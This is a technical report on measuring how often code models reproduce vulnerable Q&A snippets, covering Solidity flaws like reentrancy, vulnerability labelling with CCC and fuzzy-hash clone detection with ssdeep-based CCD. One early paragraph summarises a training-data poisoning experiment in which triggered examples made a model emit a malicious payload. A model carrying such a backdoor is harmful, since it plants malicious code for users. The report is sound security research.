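# Measuring how often code models reproduce insecure Q&A snippets with fuzzy-hash clone detection

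## Insecure code from Q&A sites, and what it means for a model to reproduce it

A code model is a large language model that writes software on request. Its developers train it on a very large body of text and source code, much of it from public websites, and some of that code is insecure. Code models also write insecure code. A tool built to detect copying by humans might show how often they are repeating a particular insecure snippet from their training data, which a count of the flaws in their output cannot show.

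Weiss, Torres and Wendland (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Copying-and-Pasting Vulnerable Solidity Code Snippets*, took snippets from two question-and-answer (Q&A) sites, identified those with known security flaws, and searched 323,328 programs on the Ethereum blockchain for near-copies. They found them in thousands of programs. Their search compares only the text of the code and works on fragments that do not compile, so a researcher could in principle run it on a model's output instead of Ethereum programs.

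Coding agents produce plenty of insecure code to examine. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

Researchers usually blame the training data when models write insecure code. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), a study of students who use model-written code, says that models pick up insecure practices from open-source projects and then reproduce them. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), models asked for a Python function that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher, wrote code that used a hard-coded key and ECB mode. ECB mode leaks patterns because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks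 of ciphertext. The paper traces this insecure code to the training data, which is very likely right. But a model could use ECB mode because it stored one bad example or because thousands of programmers made the same choice in the code it learned from, and the paper's explanation doesn't distinguish between these causes.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review, counts ten papers that associate vulnerable training examples with security weaknesses in generated code. It also describes a controlled experiment in which researchers added malicious examples of hardware-description code to a training set, each containing a trigger. The trained model wrote the malicious payload when the trigger appeared. This shows that a model can reproduce specific training code, but the experiment did not measure how often models reproduce ordinary insecure snippets.

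### How snippets get into software

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with a few lines of code ready to paste. Ethereum Stack Exchange is a sister site for Ethereum programmers. The person answering usually wants to show one thing working and leaves out the checks that a finished program would need. This report uses "vulnerable snippet" to mean a piece of code posted on such a site that contains a known security flaw, even if the code is incomplete or doesn't compile.

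*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 122 Stack Overflow users in which 79% had copied code from the site within the past month, and about half had done so without crediting the post.

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from insecure Q&A code is a study of Android apps, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a classifier on 1,360 hand-labelled snippets and used it to mark 1,161 security-related snippets as insecure. They then searched 1,305,820 free apps for clones of all the security-related snippets, secure and insecure. They found clones in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

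Most of those cases come from one snippet. Of the 196,403 apps with an insecure snippet, 180,388 contained an empty `TrustManager`. An app uses this component to decide whether to trust a server's security certificate, and an empty one accepts every certificate, so an attacker on the network can pose as the server. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those scanned. The empty `TrustManager` is a serious flaw but poor evidence of copying, because anyone who wants to switch off the check has to supply the same few methods and leave them empty, so independently written versions look much alike. Fischer and colleagues had to match this snippet by its method names because the empty methods contained no code to compare.

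They also concede that a third source could have supplied both Stack Overflow and the apps. They cite the higher view counts of the snippets found in the most apps as evidence of copying. But in their results, 198,347 apps matched a snippet from a question, while 40,786 matched one from an answer. A question often shows code that its author already has, so some of this code was probably in circulation before anyone posted it.

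Verdi and colleagues studied C++ code, starting with GitHub files that credit copied code by linking to a Stack Overflow answer. They gathered 72,483 snippets from the linked answers, counting every edited version, and reduced them to 2,056 groups of identical code. After 868 hours of manual review, they found 99 vulnerable snippets from 69 answers, with 31 kinds of flaw.

The paper's abstract reports that 2,859 GitHub projects reused these snippets, and Stack Overflow's own blog repeated a figure of over 2,800. But 2,859 is the number of files that link to one of the 69 answers, and a programmer can link to an answer while using only the idea or a corrected version of the code. When the researchers searched the files for telltale fragments of the flawed code, they found 287 that might contain it. Developers had repaired 34 of those, and the other 253 still had the flaw. The researchers also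 sent 174 warnings to the projects. Fifteen developers replied; two reported a fix and eight preferred to leave the code alone.

A measurement on code models could go wrong in the same ways. One very common snippet can dominate the total, and code can be connected to a vulnerable post without containing its flaw. Model output also doesn't link to the source post, so a study can't start from links as Verdi and colleagues did and must rely mainly on the text itself.

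The posts also change, because users keep adding and editing them. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six security studies of the site on newer data, and four produced significantly different results. The findings still held for the two studies on misuse of Java's cryptography functions, including the one by Fischer and colleagues. Verdi and colleagues' study was not one of the six.

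### Smart contracts and Solidity

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Ethereum is the most widely used blockchain for such programs. Its guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, states that their code "cannot be changed once created". Programmers usually write smart contracts in Solidity, a language that somewhat resembles JavaScript. They compile the Solidity into lower-level code and deploy the result by sending a special transaction to the network.

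To fix a security hole in a smart contract, a developer has to deploy a corrected contract at a new address and move the users and their money over, whereas a program on an ordinary server can be edited in place. Some developers plan for this with a proxy, a small permanent contract that forwards each call to a second, replaceable one, but forwarding is also risky. Weiss and colleagues report that attackers took 153,037 ether, Ethereum's currency, from the Parity Wallet in 2017 because a contract forwarded calls that it should have rejected.

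Anyone can inspect a deployed contract and call it, and many contracts hold a lot of money. In 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether from a contract called the DAO, and Ethereum's transaction history was rewritten in the aftermath.

In *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts*, Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan (2026) had three models write 1,033 Solidity contracts and ran Slither, an automatic checker, on them. Slither raised at least one warning of low severity or above on 47.4% of GPT-4.1's contracts, 53.2% of Gemini 2.5's and over 75% of Claude Sonnet's. Length may explain part of the gap, since Sonnet's contracts averaged 222 lines and GPT-4.1's only 33. The researchers based their prompts on contracts known to be vulnerable but gave the models only a description of what each contract should do, so the models supplied the flaws themselves. The experiment could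 not establish whether they did so from memory of particular contracts.

### Four types of clone

In software engineering, clones are similar pieces of code, and Weiss and colleagues divide them into four standard types. The function below, which pays callers whatever they have deposited, can illustrate all four.

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
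    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is the caller's address. The function looks up the caller's balance, sends that much ether, checks that the payment went through, and only then sets the balance to zero. This order is unsafe because, if the caller is itself a contract, receiving the ether can trigger code in it that calls `withdraw` again. The balance has not yet changed, so the function pays again, and this can repeat. Programmers call this reentrancy, and the DAO attacker exploited a flaw of this kind.

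A Type I clone differs only in layout and comments:

```solidity
// Return the caller's deposit
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];

    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");  // pay
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

In a Type II clone the names, or fixed values such as numbers and strings, may differ as well:

```solidity
function cashOut() public {
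    uint owed = deposits[msg.sender];
    (bool sent, ) = msg.sender.call{value: owed}("");
    require(sent);
    deposits[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

A Type III clone also has statements added, changed or removed. This one gains a check at the top and a log entry at the bottom:

```solidity
function cashOut() public {
    require(!paused);
    uint owed = deposits[msg.sender];
    (bool sent, ) = msg.sender.call{value: owed}("");
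    require(sent);
    deposits[msg.sender] = 0;
    emit CashedOut(msg.sender, owed);
}
```

A Type IV clone does the same job in different text. The version below hands the payment to a helper function, written in a lower-level notation, and clears the balance with another keyword:

```solidity
function withdraw() external {
    if (!pay(msg.sender, balances[msg.sender])) revert();
    delete balances[msg.sender];
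}

function pay(address to, uint sum) private returns (bool done) {
    assembly { done := call(gas(), to, sum, 0, 0, 0, 0) }
}
```

All five versions are vulnerable, but a small edit can fix the flaw. Moving the line that zeroes the balance above the line that sends the ether still produces a Type III clone of the original, but a second call can no longer withdraw anything. Code that resembles a vulnerable snippet may therefore be safe, and has to be checked for the flaw.

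### Three ways for a model to reproduce a flaw

Suppose the original `withdraw` function was in a model's training data. A user asks the model for a contract that holds deposits, and the model writes a withdrawal function with the same vulnerability. It may have repeated the snippet verbatim or with small edits, such as new names or an extra check. Or it may have written new code with a mistake it learned from the many contracts in its training data that send the money before updating the balance, in which case the flaw has no single source.

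Researchers say a model has memorised a training sequence when its weights store that sequence and give it unusually high probability, so that the model repeats it with or without small edits. If a model repeats an insecure snippet, its developers can remove that snippet from the training data or block it in the output. If the model has instead learned a widespread insecure habit from many examples, removing one of them would change almost nothing.

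Matching flaws alone do not show whether a model copied a snippet or produced the same weakness independently. In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) put Java security questions from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and compared 108 of its snippets with 108 from the human answers. Of the questions on which at least one source produced vulnerable code, both did so on 81%. This is close to the 78% expected by chance, because each source was vulnerable on nearly nine questions in ten (77 and 75 out of 87). Only 25% of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in both sources, although the same types of weakness, led by poor choices of cryptographic algorithm, were most common in both. Shared coding habits would produce about this pattern. However, Hamer and colleagues compared flaws, not the text of the code, so some of the snippets could still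 be copies.

A method that compares text can detect verbatim repetition, as well as repetition with small edits that leave enough of the original intact. This covers Type I and Type II clones and the milder cases of Type III. The method cannot detect a learned habit as such. New code with an old flaw usually doesn't resemble any snippet closely enough to match, and when it does, the method wrongly reports a copy. This error is most likely with short, conventional code. The `withdraw` function, for example, has three statements and a check, and programmers who make the same mistake independently will write much the same lines.

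Fuzzy-hash clone detection cannot find Type IV clones. Weiss and colleagues accepted that limit because they were looking for people who copy and paste, and people who copy to save work rarely rewrite a whole snippet. That reasoning does not apply to a model, which can produce a restructured version as easily as a faithful one. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) found models reproducing the behaviour of particular training functions in different text.

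## Building a reference set of vulnerable snippets

To look for copies of insecure code, a researcher first needs a reference set of snippets labelled as vulnerable to compare other code against. Mistakes in this set carry over into every later count, which will miss copies of any vulnerable snippet the set lacks and wrongly include copies of any harmless snippet it contains.

### Collecting the snippets

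Weiss and colleagues crawled Stack Overflow and Ethereum Stack Exchange for posts tagged "solidity", up to the end of June 2023. They found 39,434 snippets in 25,653 posts, about 70% of them on Ethereum Stack Exchange. Some were JavaScript or pseudocode, so the researchers kept only snippets containing at least one of the 166 Solidity keywords, out of 251, that JavaScript doesn't share. That left 25,725 snippets. This filter probably removes short fragments most often, since they have fewer words that could qualify.

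Their parser could read 19,870 of these snippets and rejected 5,855. Removing duplicates from the readable ones left 18,660, of which CCC (the CPG Contract Checker), their tool for finding vulnerabilities, flagged 4,596, or about a quarter. The rejected snippets were never labeled, but a model may still have learned from them, and a count based on this set would miss any flaws it repeated from them.

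The parsed snippets range from 1 to 775 lines, with a median of 12 and a mean of 22. Just over half (54.2%) contain a contract definition, 38% contain only functions, and 7.8% are bare statements. The shortest snippets are the most likely to match by coincidence. When Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub projects for Stack Overflow code in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*, they excluded snippets under ten lines because many were boilerplate and would have produced too many meaningless matches. Because the median Solidity snippet is only 12 lines long, the same rule would remove a large share of the set, including some dangerous one-liners, but the remaining matches would be better evidence of copying.

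In October 2024, Weiss and colleagues published a 2.6-gigabyte archive with the crawled snippets, CCC's input and output, and the intermediate results, so anyone who wants to try this can skip the crawl.

### How CCC reads incomplete code

Most tools that check smart contracts need code that compiles, and snippets often don't. Solidity's grammar requires statements to be inside functions and functions to be inside contracts. Weiss and colleagues relaxed the grammar to accept functions and statements on their own, let a line break end a statement when the semicolon is missing, and ignore placeholders for omitted code, such as "...". This let them parse 3,133 more snippets than the standard grammar could. Where the surrounding contract or function is missing, CCC adds an inferred one.

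CCC then turns the code into a code property graph (CPG). Its nodes are pieces of the program, such as variables, comparisons and function calls. The links between them record syntax (which piece is part of which), evaluation order or data flow. For example, `if (msg.sender == owner)` is a common test of whether the caller owns the contract. The order links run from `msg.sender` to `owner`, then to the comparison, then to the `if`. The data links run from both values to the comparison and then to the `if`. By following the data links, a tool can establish that the decision depends on who is calling, even if the programmer stored the caller's address under another name earlier.

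The underlying graph library, from the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, can handle missing code. The researchers extended it for Solidity. For example, they added a `Rollback` node to mark where a contract cancels a transaction and undoes its effects, as `revert` does. They also added support for modifiers, which are reusable checks that a programmer attaches to a function by name, such as `onlyOwner`. CCC copies a modifier's code into each function that uses it. If a snippet uses `onlyOwner` without defining it, CCC has no code to copy and can't determine what the check does. CCC also doesn't model assembly, a lower-level notation that appears in 3.6% of snippets.

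### From graph to label

CCC searches the graph with 17 hand-written queries. They cover the ten categories of the Decentralized Application Security Project (DASP), a widely used list of smart-contract flaws. Each query starts with a base pattern, the arrangement of nodes and links that every instance of the flaw contains. It may add conditions of relevance, which must also hold for the pattern to be dangerous. It also excludes code with a known mitigation, such as a lock or an access check.

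One query targets this line, a simplified form of the flaw behind the Parity Wallet theft:

```solidity
function() {lib.delegatecall(msg.data);}
```

A function without a name is the contract's default function, which runs when a caller calls a function the contract doesn't have. This one uses `delegatecall` to forward the whole request, `msg.data`, to a library contract, so the library's code runs with control over the first contract's data and money. A caller can therefore reach sensitive library functions that the programmer never meant to expose.

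The base pattern is a path through an unnamed function that reaches `delegatecall`, or its older equivalent `callcode`, and doesn't end in a rollback, which would undo whatever the library had done. The condition of relevance is that `msg.data` flows into the call, since otherwise the caller could not choose what to run. The mitigation is a check of the contents of `msg.data` along the path, with one outcome that avoids the call or rolls back. Checking only the length doesn't count.

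The line above matches the base pattern and the condition and has no such test, so CCC flags it. Adding `if (msg.data[0] != 0x2e) revert();` before the call should clear it. However, the query only checks that a test exists, so a badly chosen test would also clear the function. The snippet also doesn't show what `lib` contains, and the code may be harmless if the library has no sensitive functions.

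### How accurate the labels are

Weiss and colleagues tested CCC on 140 Solidity files from SmartBugs Curated, a public collection with labelled flaws. The files contained 204 flaws in nine categories. To imitate Q&A snippets, they also extracted each function that contained a flaw, and each flawed statement with up to five surrounding statements and no function header. Precision is the share of CCC's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the labelled flaws that it reported.

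| Input | Flaws found (of 204) | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 158 | 13 | 92.3% | 77.4% |
| Single functions | 146 | 6 | 96.0% | 71.5% |
| Statements | 121 | 2 | 98.3% | 59.3% |

CCC did better on whole files than the eight established tools the researchers tested alongside it. The runner-up, Conkas, found 115 flaws and made 52 false reports. Six of CCC's 13 false reports were arguably correct, because CCC had found the labelled flaw but placed it at a different point in the code.

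Recall falls on fragments because they lack evidence that the queries need. A single function can't show a flaw that arises from the way two functions interact. Bare statements lack even the function header. The arithmetic query, for instance, requires a value to flow from a function's parameter into a calculation, because callers control the parameters. In a function that starts `function credit(address to, uint value)`, the line `balances[to] += value` meets that requirement. Without the header, nothing shows that `value` comes from the caller.

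These figures probably overstate how well CCC labels Q&A snippets. Of the 204 flaws, 75 are unchecked low-level calls, where a contract ignores the failure of a payment or other call, and CCC found all of them. It found 83 of the other 129, or 64%. For precision, the researchers counted a false report only if it belonged to the category that the test file was meant to illustrate, so a mistaken reentrancy warning on a file about arithmetic did not lower CCC's score. They did this because the files are labelled for only one category, and they treated the other tools the same way. Every function and statement in the two fragment tests also contained a real flaw, while many Q&A snippets contain none and give CCC more chances to be wrong. When the researchers later checked 100 matched pairs by hand, 31 of the snippets had the wrong label.

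Running CCC on a model's output as well as on the snippet would identify repaired copies but do little to correct wrong labels, because a query that wrongly flags a harmless snippet will usually flag a close copy too. Someone has to inspect a random sample of the flagged snippets by hand, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many flaws CCC missed.

Another way to label fragments is to complete them first. In *Identifying Smart Contract Security Issues in Code Snippets from Stack Overflow*, Chen, Grundy and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to fill in the missing code. They then analysed the result with symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths using symbols in place of actual inputs. Their tool, SOChecker, discards the paths that the model added, so that the model's mistakes aren't attributed to the snippet. The model completed 75.5% of 897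 snippets, so SOChecker lost about as large a share as Weiss and colleagues lost to parsing.

SOChecker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.2% on the snippets. GPT-4 scored 33.2% when asked to find the flaws directly, and GPT-3.5 scored 20.9%, but both models are now too old for these scores to be good evidence of how a current one would perform. CCC's results on single functions give an F1 score of about 82%, but the test sets were too different for this to show that CCC is better.

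A labeller can also be far less precise on new data than in its published evaluation. DICOS, a tool for C, C++ and Android code, marks a snippet as insecure if its first and latest versions differ by certain kinds of edit. Its developers reported 91% precision. When Jallow and Bugiel ran it on posts up to June 2022 and checked samples by hand, they measured 11%. They attribute the drop to changes in Stack Overflow's content, but differences between the released code and the version the developers tested may also have contributed. On the original data, the released code flagged 26,550 posts, while the developers had reported 12,458.

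### Flaws that depend on the surroundings

Code alone is not enough to label every fragment, because some flaws depend on things outside the fragment. This especially affects three of DASP's categories, which are also among the most common. Of the 616 flagged snippets that Weiss and colleagues later found in vulnerable contracts, 239 were flagged for short addresses, 178 for arithmetic and 159 for front-running. (A snippet can have more than one flag.) SmartBugs Curated barely tests two of these categories, with one short-address flaw, which CCC found, and seven front-running flaws, of which CCC found two.

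Whether Solidity code has an arithmetic flaw can depend on the compiler version. Before version 0.8, a number that grew past its maximum wrapped round to zero without warning, which attackers could exploit to corrupt balances. From version 0.8 on, the contract cancels the transaction instead, unless the programmer turns the check off. The line `balances[to] += value` can therefore be dangerous under one version and safe under another. A complete contract normally specifies its compiler versions, but a snippet may not.

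The Solidity version matters when testing models. Of the contracts deployed in May and June 2023, 91% used version 0.8, and a model asked for a new contract will probably choose that version or later. If it then repeats an addition from a 2017 post, it has reproduced the text without the overflow flaw, but a study that ignored the version would count the code as insecure. The study should read the version from the model's output and report matches separately when no version is given.

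A short-address attack exploits the way Ethereum packs a function's inputs one after another. If a user's software passes on an address with its last byte missing, the following bytes shift forward to fill the gap, and the payment can become 256 times larger. Weiss and colleagues point out that the sender's software has to prevent this by checking the address. CCC still flags the contract, in particular when a function takes an address followed by an amount and doesn't check the length of the input. An ordinary token transfer has this form, and models often write such functions without needing a particular snippet to copy. Including these flagged snippets in the reference set could therefore inflate the count with matches that are neither dangerous nor copied.

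Ethereum transactions are usually visible before they are carried out, so a rival who spots a profitable one can try to have their own go first, which is called front running. CCC flags code that would give any sender the same benefit. This is a serious flaw in a contract that pays a prize to the first person who submits the answer to a puzzle, since a rival can copy the answer, but not in one that only lets people add themselves to a mailing list, where nobody loses by coming second. It is often unclear from a fragment which kind of contract it came from, and Weiss and colleagues consider most front-running issues to be of low impact.

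A single total for "vulnerable snippets reproduced" would mix all of this with flaws such as reentrancy, where a fragment can contain most of the evidence. Reporting these three categories separately and excluding them from the headline figure would be more informative, though it would shrink the reference set considerably.

### Posts that change

The label also depends on when someone reads the post. Jallow, Schilling and colleagues started from 7.1 million Stack Overflow snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript. About 1.5 million met their length rule and had been edited at least once, with 3.5 million versions in total. The researchers traced 4,755 versions to popular GitHub projects and found that 2,405 were out of date. Most of the missed edits were unrelated to security, but for 26 posts the newer version fixed a bug or vulnerability that was still present in 43 projects.

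Fixes to insecure answers can take years. A Stack Overflow answer from August 2009 contained Java code that could let an attacker read confidential data through a malicious XML file. Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine, added the vulnerable code in January 2012. The answer was fixed only in March 2021, after another user pointed out the problem in a comment. In the 29 cases where a comment pointed out the flaw, Jallow and colleagues found that the comment came an average of 1,394 days after the post, and the fix an average of 296 days after the comment. Half of the fixes came within 20 days of the comment, so a few very slow ones account for the 296-day average.

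*Impact of Knowledge-Sharing Platforms on Software Security and Academic Research* (Jallow, 2025) explains that Stack Overflow keeps every version of a post but displays only the latest. A crawl of the displayed posts therefore misses flaws that users have already fixed. A model trained on data collected before a fix may still repeat the old version, while the reference set would contain only the repaired one, labelled safe. If the reference set is older than the training data, the model may repeat the repaired code instead. That code can be close enough to the old version to match it, and the study would record a vulnerability that isn't there. Checking the output for the flaw catches this second error but not the first.

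The remedy is to store every version with its dates and label each one separately. One output may then match several versions of the same snippet, but the study must count it only once. Jallow and colleagues faced this problem with GitHub files, and they kept the most similar version, or the latest if there was a tie. Choosing the latest is cautious because it makes the results less likely to show a missed fix. A study of models could adopt the same rule.

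It is uncertain how much difference this would make. Jallow followed 2,370 snippets from the study of Android apps by Fischer and colleagues, 687 of them labelled insecure. Between March 2016 and September 2023, edits changed the security label of only nine, all from insecure to secure. Jallow and Bugiel found that 80.6% of the C and C++ snippets with security weaknesses had never been revised. Old versions would add little to a reference set in those languages. None of this work covers Solidity, where users may have had more reason to revise old answers because new compiler versions kept changing the language.

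## How fuzzy-hash fingerprints are made and compared

Once the reference set is labelled, the next step is to search other code for copies of each snippet. Weiss and colleagues built a second tool for this, the Contract Clone Detector (CCD). CCD uses a fuzzy hash, a technique from computer forensics, to turn each piece of code into a short string called a fingerprint. It treats two pieces as clones if their fingerprints are similar enough.

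### Ordinary and fuzzy hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Forensic examiners keep lists of the hashes of known files, such as parts of an operating system or known malware, and compare them with the hashes of files on a suspect's disk. With the usual functions, MD5 and SHA-1, two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but changing a single bit of a file gives it a completely different hash.

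One way around this is to hash the file in pieces. The disk-copying tool dcfldd computes a separate hash for every 512 bytes, so changing a byte affects only one hash. But inserting a byte near the start shifts every later byte by one, so all the later pieces differ from the originals.

*Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing* (Kornblum, 2006) describes a method that avoids this problem by using the file's content to determine where each piece ends. Kornblum adapted the method for files from spamsum, a program Tridgell (2002) wrote to recognise variants of known spam emails, and released it as ssdeep, which CCD uses.

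As ssdeep reads a file byte by byte, it updates a rolling hash of the last few bytes and a conventional hash of everything since the current piece began. After each byte, it divides the rolling hash by the block size, *b*. If the remainder is *b* − 1, the piece ends there. ssdeep then writes six bits of the conventional hash as one of 64 characters and starts a new piece. The output is the string of these characters.

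The rolling hash depends only on the last few bytes, so once it has moved past an insertion, it takes the same values as before and the boundaries fall at the same points in the original text. A small edit therefore usually changes only one or two characters of the output.

About one byte in *b*, the block size, ends a piece, so pieces average about *b* bytes. ssdeep chooses the block size from the series 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, aiming for about 64 pieces per file. For a 24,000-byte file, for example, it uses a block size of 384 (Breitinger and Baier, 2012, *Performance Issues About Context-Triggered Piecewise Hashing*). If the output has fewer than 32 characters, ssdeep halves the block size and starts again. It also makes a second string with twice the block size, because only strings made with the same block size can be compared.

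ssdeep compares two files by counting the edits that would turn one hash string into the other and converting the count into a score from 0 to 100. It reports any score above zero as a match. In informal tests, Kornblum, who wrote ssdeep, found no dissimilar files that scored above zero, although he recommended more research. CCD needs a much higher threshold because of the way it applies the hash.

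### What "seven bytes" refers to

ssdeep splits its input into pieces of varying length, which would average a few hundred bytes in the 24,000-byte example. The rolling window, the stretch of recent input that determines the rolling hash, is seven bytes wide. Kornblum's paper doesn't give this width, but the constant is in Tridgell's original code and in Debian Linux's copy of ssdeep's source file, *fuzzy.c*. Weiss and colleagues incorrectly write that ssdeep splits its input into seven-byte pieces by default. The earlier *Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar mistake about spamsum.

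Breitinger and Baier noticed that ssdeep's code rounds up in a calculation where the published formula rounds down, and Jakobs, Lambertz and Hilgert (2022) report further inconsistencies between the description and the program. Researchers who want to reproduce CCD's fingerprints should therefore use the ssdeep program rather than rewrite it from the paper.

The text `msg`, which appears in most Solidity contracts as part of `msg.sender`, is a simple example. For an input this short, ssdeep uses its minimum block size, 3, so a piece ends whenever the rolling hash divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2.

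| Input so far | Rolling hash | Remainder after division by 3 | Character written |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m` | 981 | 0 | none |
| `ms` | 5,222 | 2 | `r` |
| `msg` | 115,442 | 2 | `C` |
| end of input | | | `n` |

ssdeep splits `msg` into two pieces, `ms` and `g`, and writes one character for each. It always adds one more character for whatever follows the last boundary, and that character is `n` when nothing follows. The result is `rCn`, which appears wherever `msg` belongs in the fingerprints that Weiss and colleagues print. If ssdeep cut its input every seven bytes, `msg` would fit in one piece and produce one character.

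### How CCD prepares the code

CCD first removes comments, spaces and line breaks, so Type I clones become identical. It then parses what remains with the same relaxed grammar as CCC.

CCD then replaces the names the programmer chose. Every contract becomes `c`, every library `l`, every function `f` and every modifier `m`. Variables and parameters take the name of their declared type, so `amount` and `value` both become `uint` if both are unsigned integers. It also replaces every text string with the same placeholder and drops keywords such as `public` and `view` from function headers. It keeps numbers, because changing a number can create or remove a vulnerability. A Type II clone that differs from the original only in its names therefore gets an identical fingerprint, but one with a changed number does not.

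CCD discards some details that matter for security, such as whether a function is `public` or `internal`. Anyone can call a `public` function, but only the contract's own code can call an `internal` one. A function that sends away all the contract's money may therefore be a serious flaw if it is `public` and harmless if it is `internal`, but the two versions look the same once CCD has removed the keyword.

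Even if a programmer or model copies a function from a snippet letter for letter, CCD can also give the copy a different fingerprint, because it assumes that any variable the snippet doesn't declare is a `uint`. Suppose someone posts a function that compares `msg.sender` with `owner` but leaves out the declaration of `owner`. CCD labels the variable `uint` in the snippet, but `address` in a complete contract that declares it as an address. This probably affects many of the snippets that contain only functions, with no contract around them.

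Finally, CCD splits the code into tokens, the smallest meaningful units, such as keywords, names and operators. It ignores declarations of events and of the contract's stored variables, and drops brackets and semicolons. For example, the statement `msg.sender.transfer(uint)` becomes six tokens: `msg`, a dot, `sender`, another dot, `transfer` and `uint`.

### Hashing one token at a time

Weiss and colleagues give ssdeep each token separately and join the results, rather than giving it the whole text at once. They put a full stop between functions and a colon between contracts so that CCD can later compare functions individually.

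This changes what the hash does. ssdeep starts afresh with every token, so its rolling window never covers parts of two tokens at once, and a given token always produces the same characters. Applying ssdeep's published constants to one token at a time yields this list, which reproduces the withdrawal functions in the paper's own example:

| Token | Characters |
|---|---|
| `function` | `TMQ` |
| `f` | `D` |
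| `uint` | `Zl` |
| `msg` | `rCn` |
| `.` | `L` |
| `sender` | `Vy` |
| `transfer` | `rm` |
| `require` | `7Q` |
| `==` | `1n` |
| `address` | `oBDW` |

A CCD fingerprint is essentially a list of the code's tokens in shorthand. The fuzzy hash was meant to find stable boundaries in a long stream of bytes, but here the parser has already found them. The hash only abbreviates each token using a fixed code, so a lookup table could replace it.

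The paper's example contains at least one exception, the assignment `address=msg.sender`, which CCD seems to have hashed as a single unit to give `oBDfuw`. This hash begins with the same three characters as the hash of `address` alone, so the fuzzy hash still works as designed on longer units. But CCD split the comparison `msg.sender == owner` in the same example into separate tokens, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

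An advantage of hashing by token is that an added statement only inserts its own characters into the fingerprint, whereas in ordinary ssdeep it could also change the piece next to it. The fingerprint is also easier to interpret, since a researcher can use the characters that differ to work out which tokens changed.

The drawbacks are less obvious. The encoding gives tokens weights that have no basis in security or copying. Replacing `address` can count as four edits, while replacing a dot counts as one. Different tokens can also share a code. The keyword `constructor`, which marks the function that runs when a contract is created, becomes `1n`, the same as `==`. The fingerprint also isn't very short. A one-line withdrawal function whose tokens contain 36 characters gets a 17-character fingerprint, while ssdeep reduces a 24,000-byte file to about 64 characters.

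The drawbacks also explain why CCD can't treat every score above zero as a match. In a normal ssdeep string, one character may depend on hundreds of bytes, so a run of matching characters is good evidence of shared content. In CCD fingerprints, a shared run such as `rCnLVy` means only that both programs contain `msg.sender`. The fingerprint of every ordinary function begins with `TMQD`, which stands for `function f`. Before comparing two strings, ssdeep removes repeated sequences because they carry little information, but the description of CCD includes no such step.

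For a few thousand snippets and tens of thousands of model outputs, a researcher could skip the hash and compare the token lists directly, giving each token the same weight. This would remove the arbitrary weights and the collisions. The comparison would be slower, but that many texts don't require the speed needed at Ethereum scale. However, the results would no longer be directly comparable with those of the Ethereum study.

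### The same idea applied to compiled code

He et al. used fuzzy hashing on bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Solidity compiler produces. Bytecode is available for every deployed contract, so their method doesn't need the source code, as CCD does. They collected almost ten million contracts deployed between July 2015 and December 2018. They then removed the parts that don't affect what a contract does after deployment, deleted fixed values, and discarded duplicates, which left 78,611 distinct programs.

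They cut each program into blocks at the instructions that interrupt its normal sequence, such as `JUMP`, `RETURN` and `REVERT`, and turned each block into one character. This is closer to the original purpose of a fuzzy hash than CCD's method, because each character stands for a whole run of instructions. A small change inside a block alters one character, however many instructions it affects. In their example, an arithmetic library and a copy with a safety check removed had a similarity score of 88 out of 100.

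Bytecode contains no variable names or comments, so the researchers did not need to rename anything. But their method can't process snippets that don't compile, and different compiler versions can turn the same source into different instructions. CCD's approach is the practical one for a reference set made largely of fragments.

He and colleagues examined 100 pairs by hand at various levels of similarity and chose a threshold of 70. CCD also performed best in its own tests at a threshold of 70, which Weiss and colleagues write as 0.7. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because one changed character represents a block of instructions in one system and part of a token in the other.

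### The filter and the score

Comparing every snippet with every contract in full would be slow, so CCD starts with a rough filter. It cuts each fingerprint into overlapping sequences of *N* characters, called N-grams, and stores them in a search database. With *N* = 3, the fingerprint `TMQDZl` contains `TMQ`, `MQD`, `QDZ` and `DZl`. CCD fully compares two fingerprints only if the candidate contains at least a fraction η of the N-grams in the fingerprint it is searching for. Weiss and colleagues set η to 0.5.

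For the candidates that remain, CCD compares the functions one by one. It calculates the edit distance between two function fingerprints, which is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It then converts the distance into a score δ (delta):

δ = 100 × (length of the longer fingerprint − edit distance) ÷ length of the longer fingerprint

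Identical functions score 100. For each part of the first fingerprint, CCD finds the part of the second with the highest δ, then averages these δ values to get the final score. The order of the functions therefore doesn't affect the score, but the order of statements within a function does.

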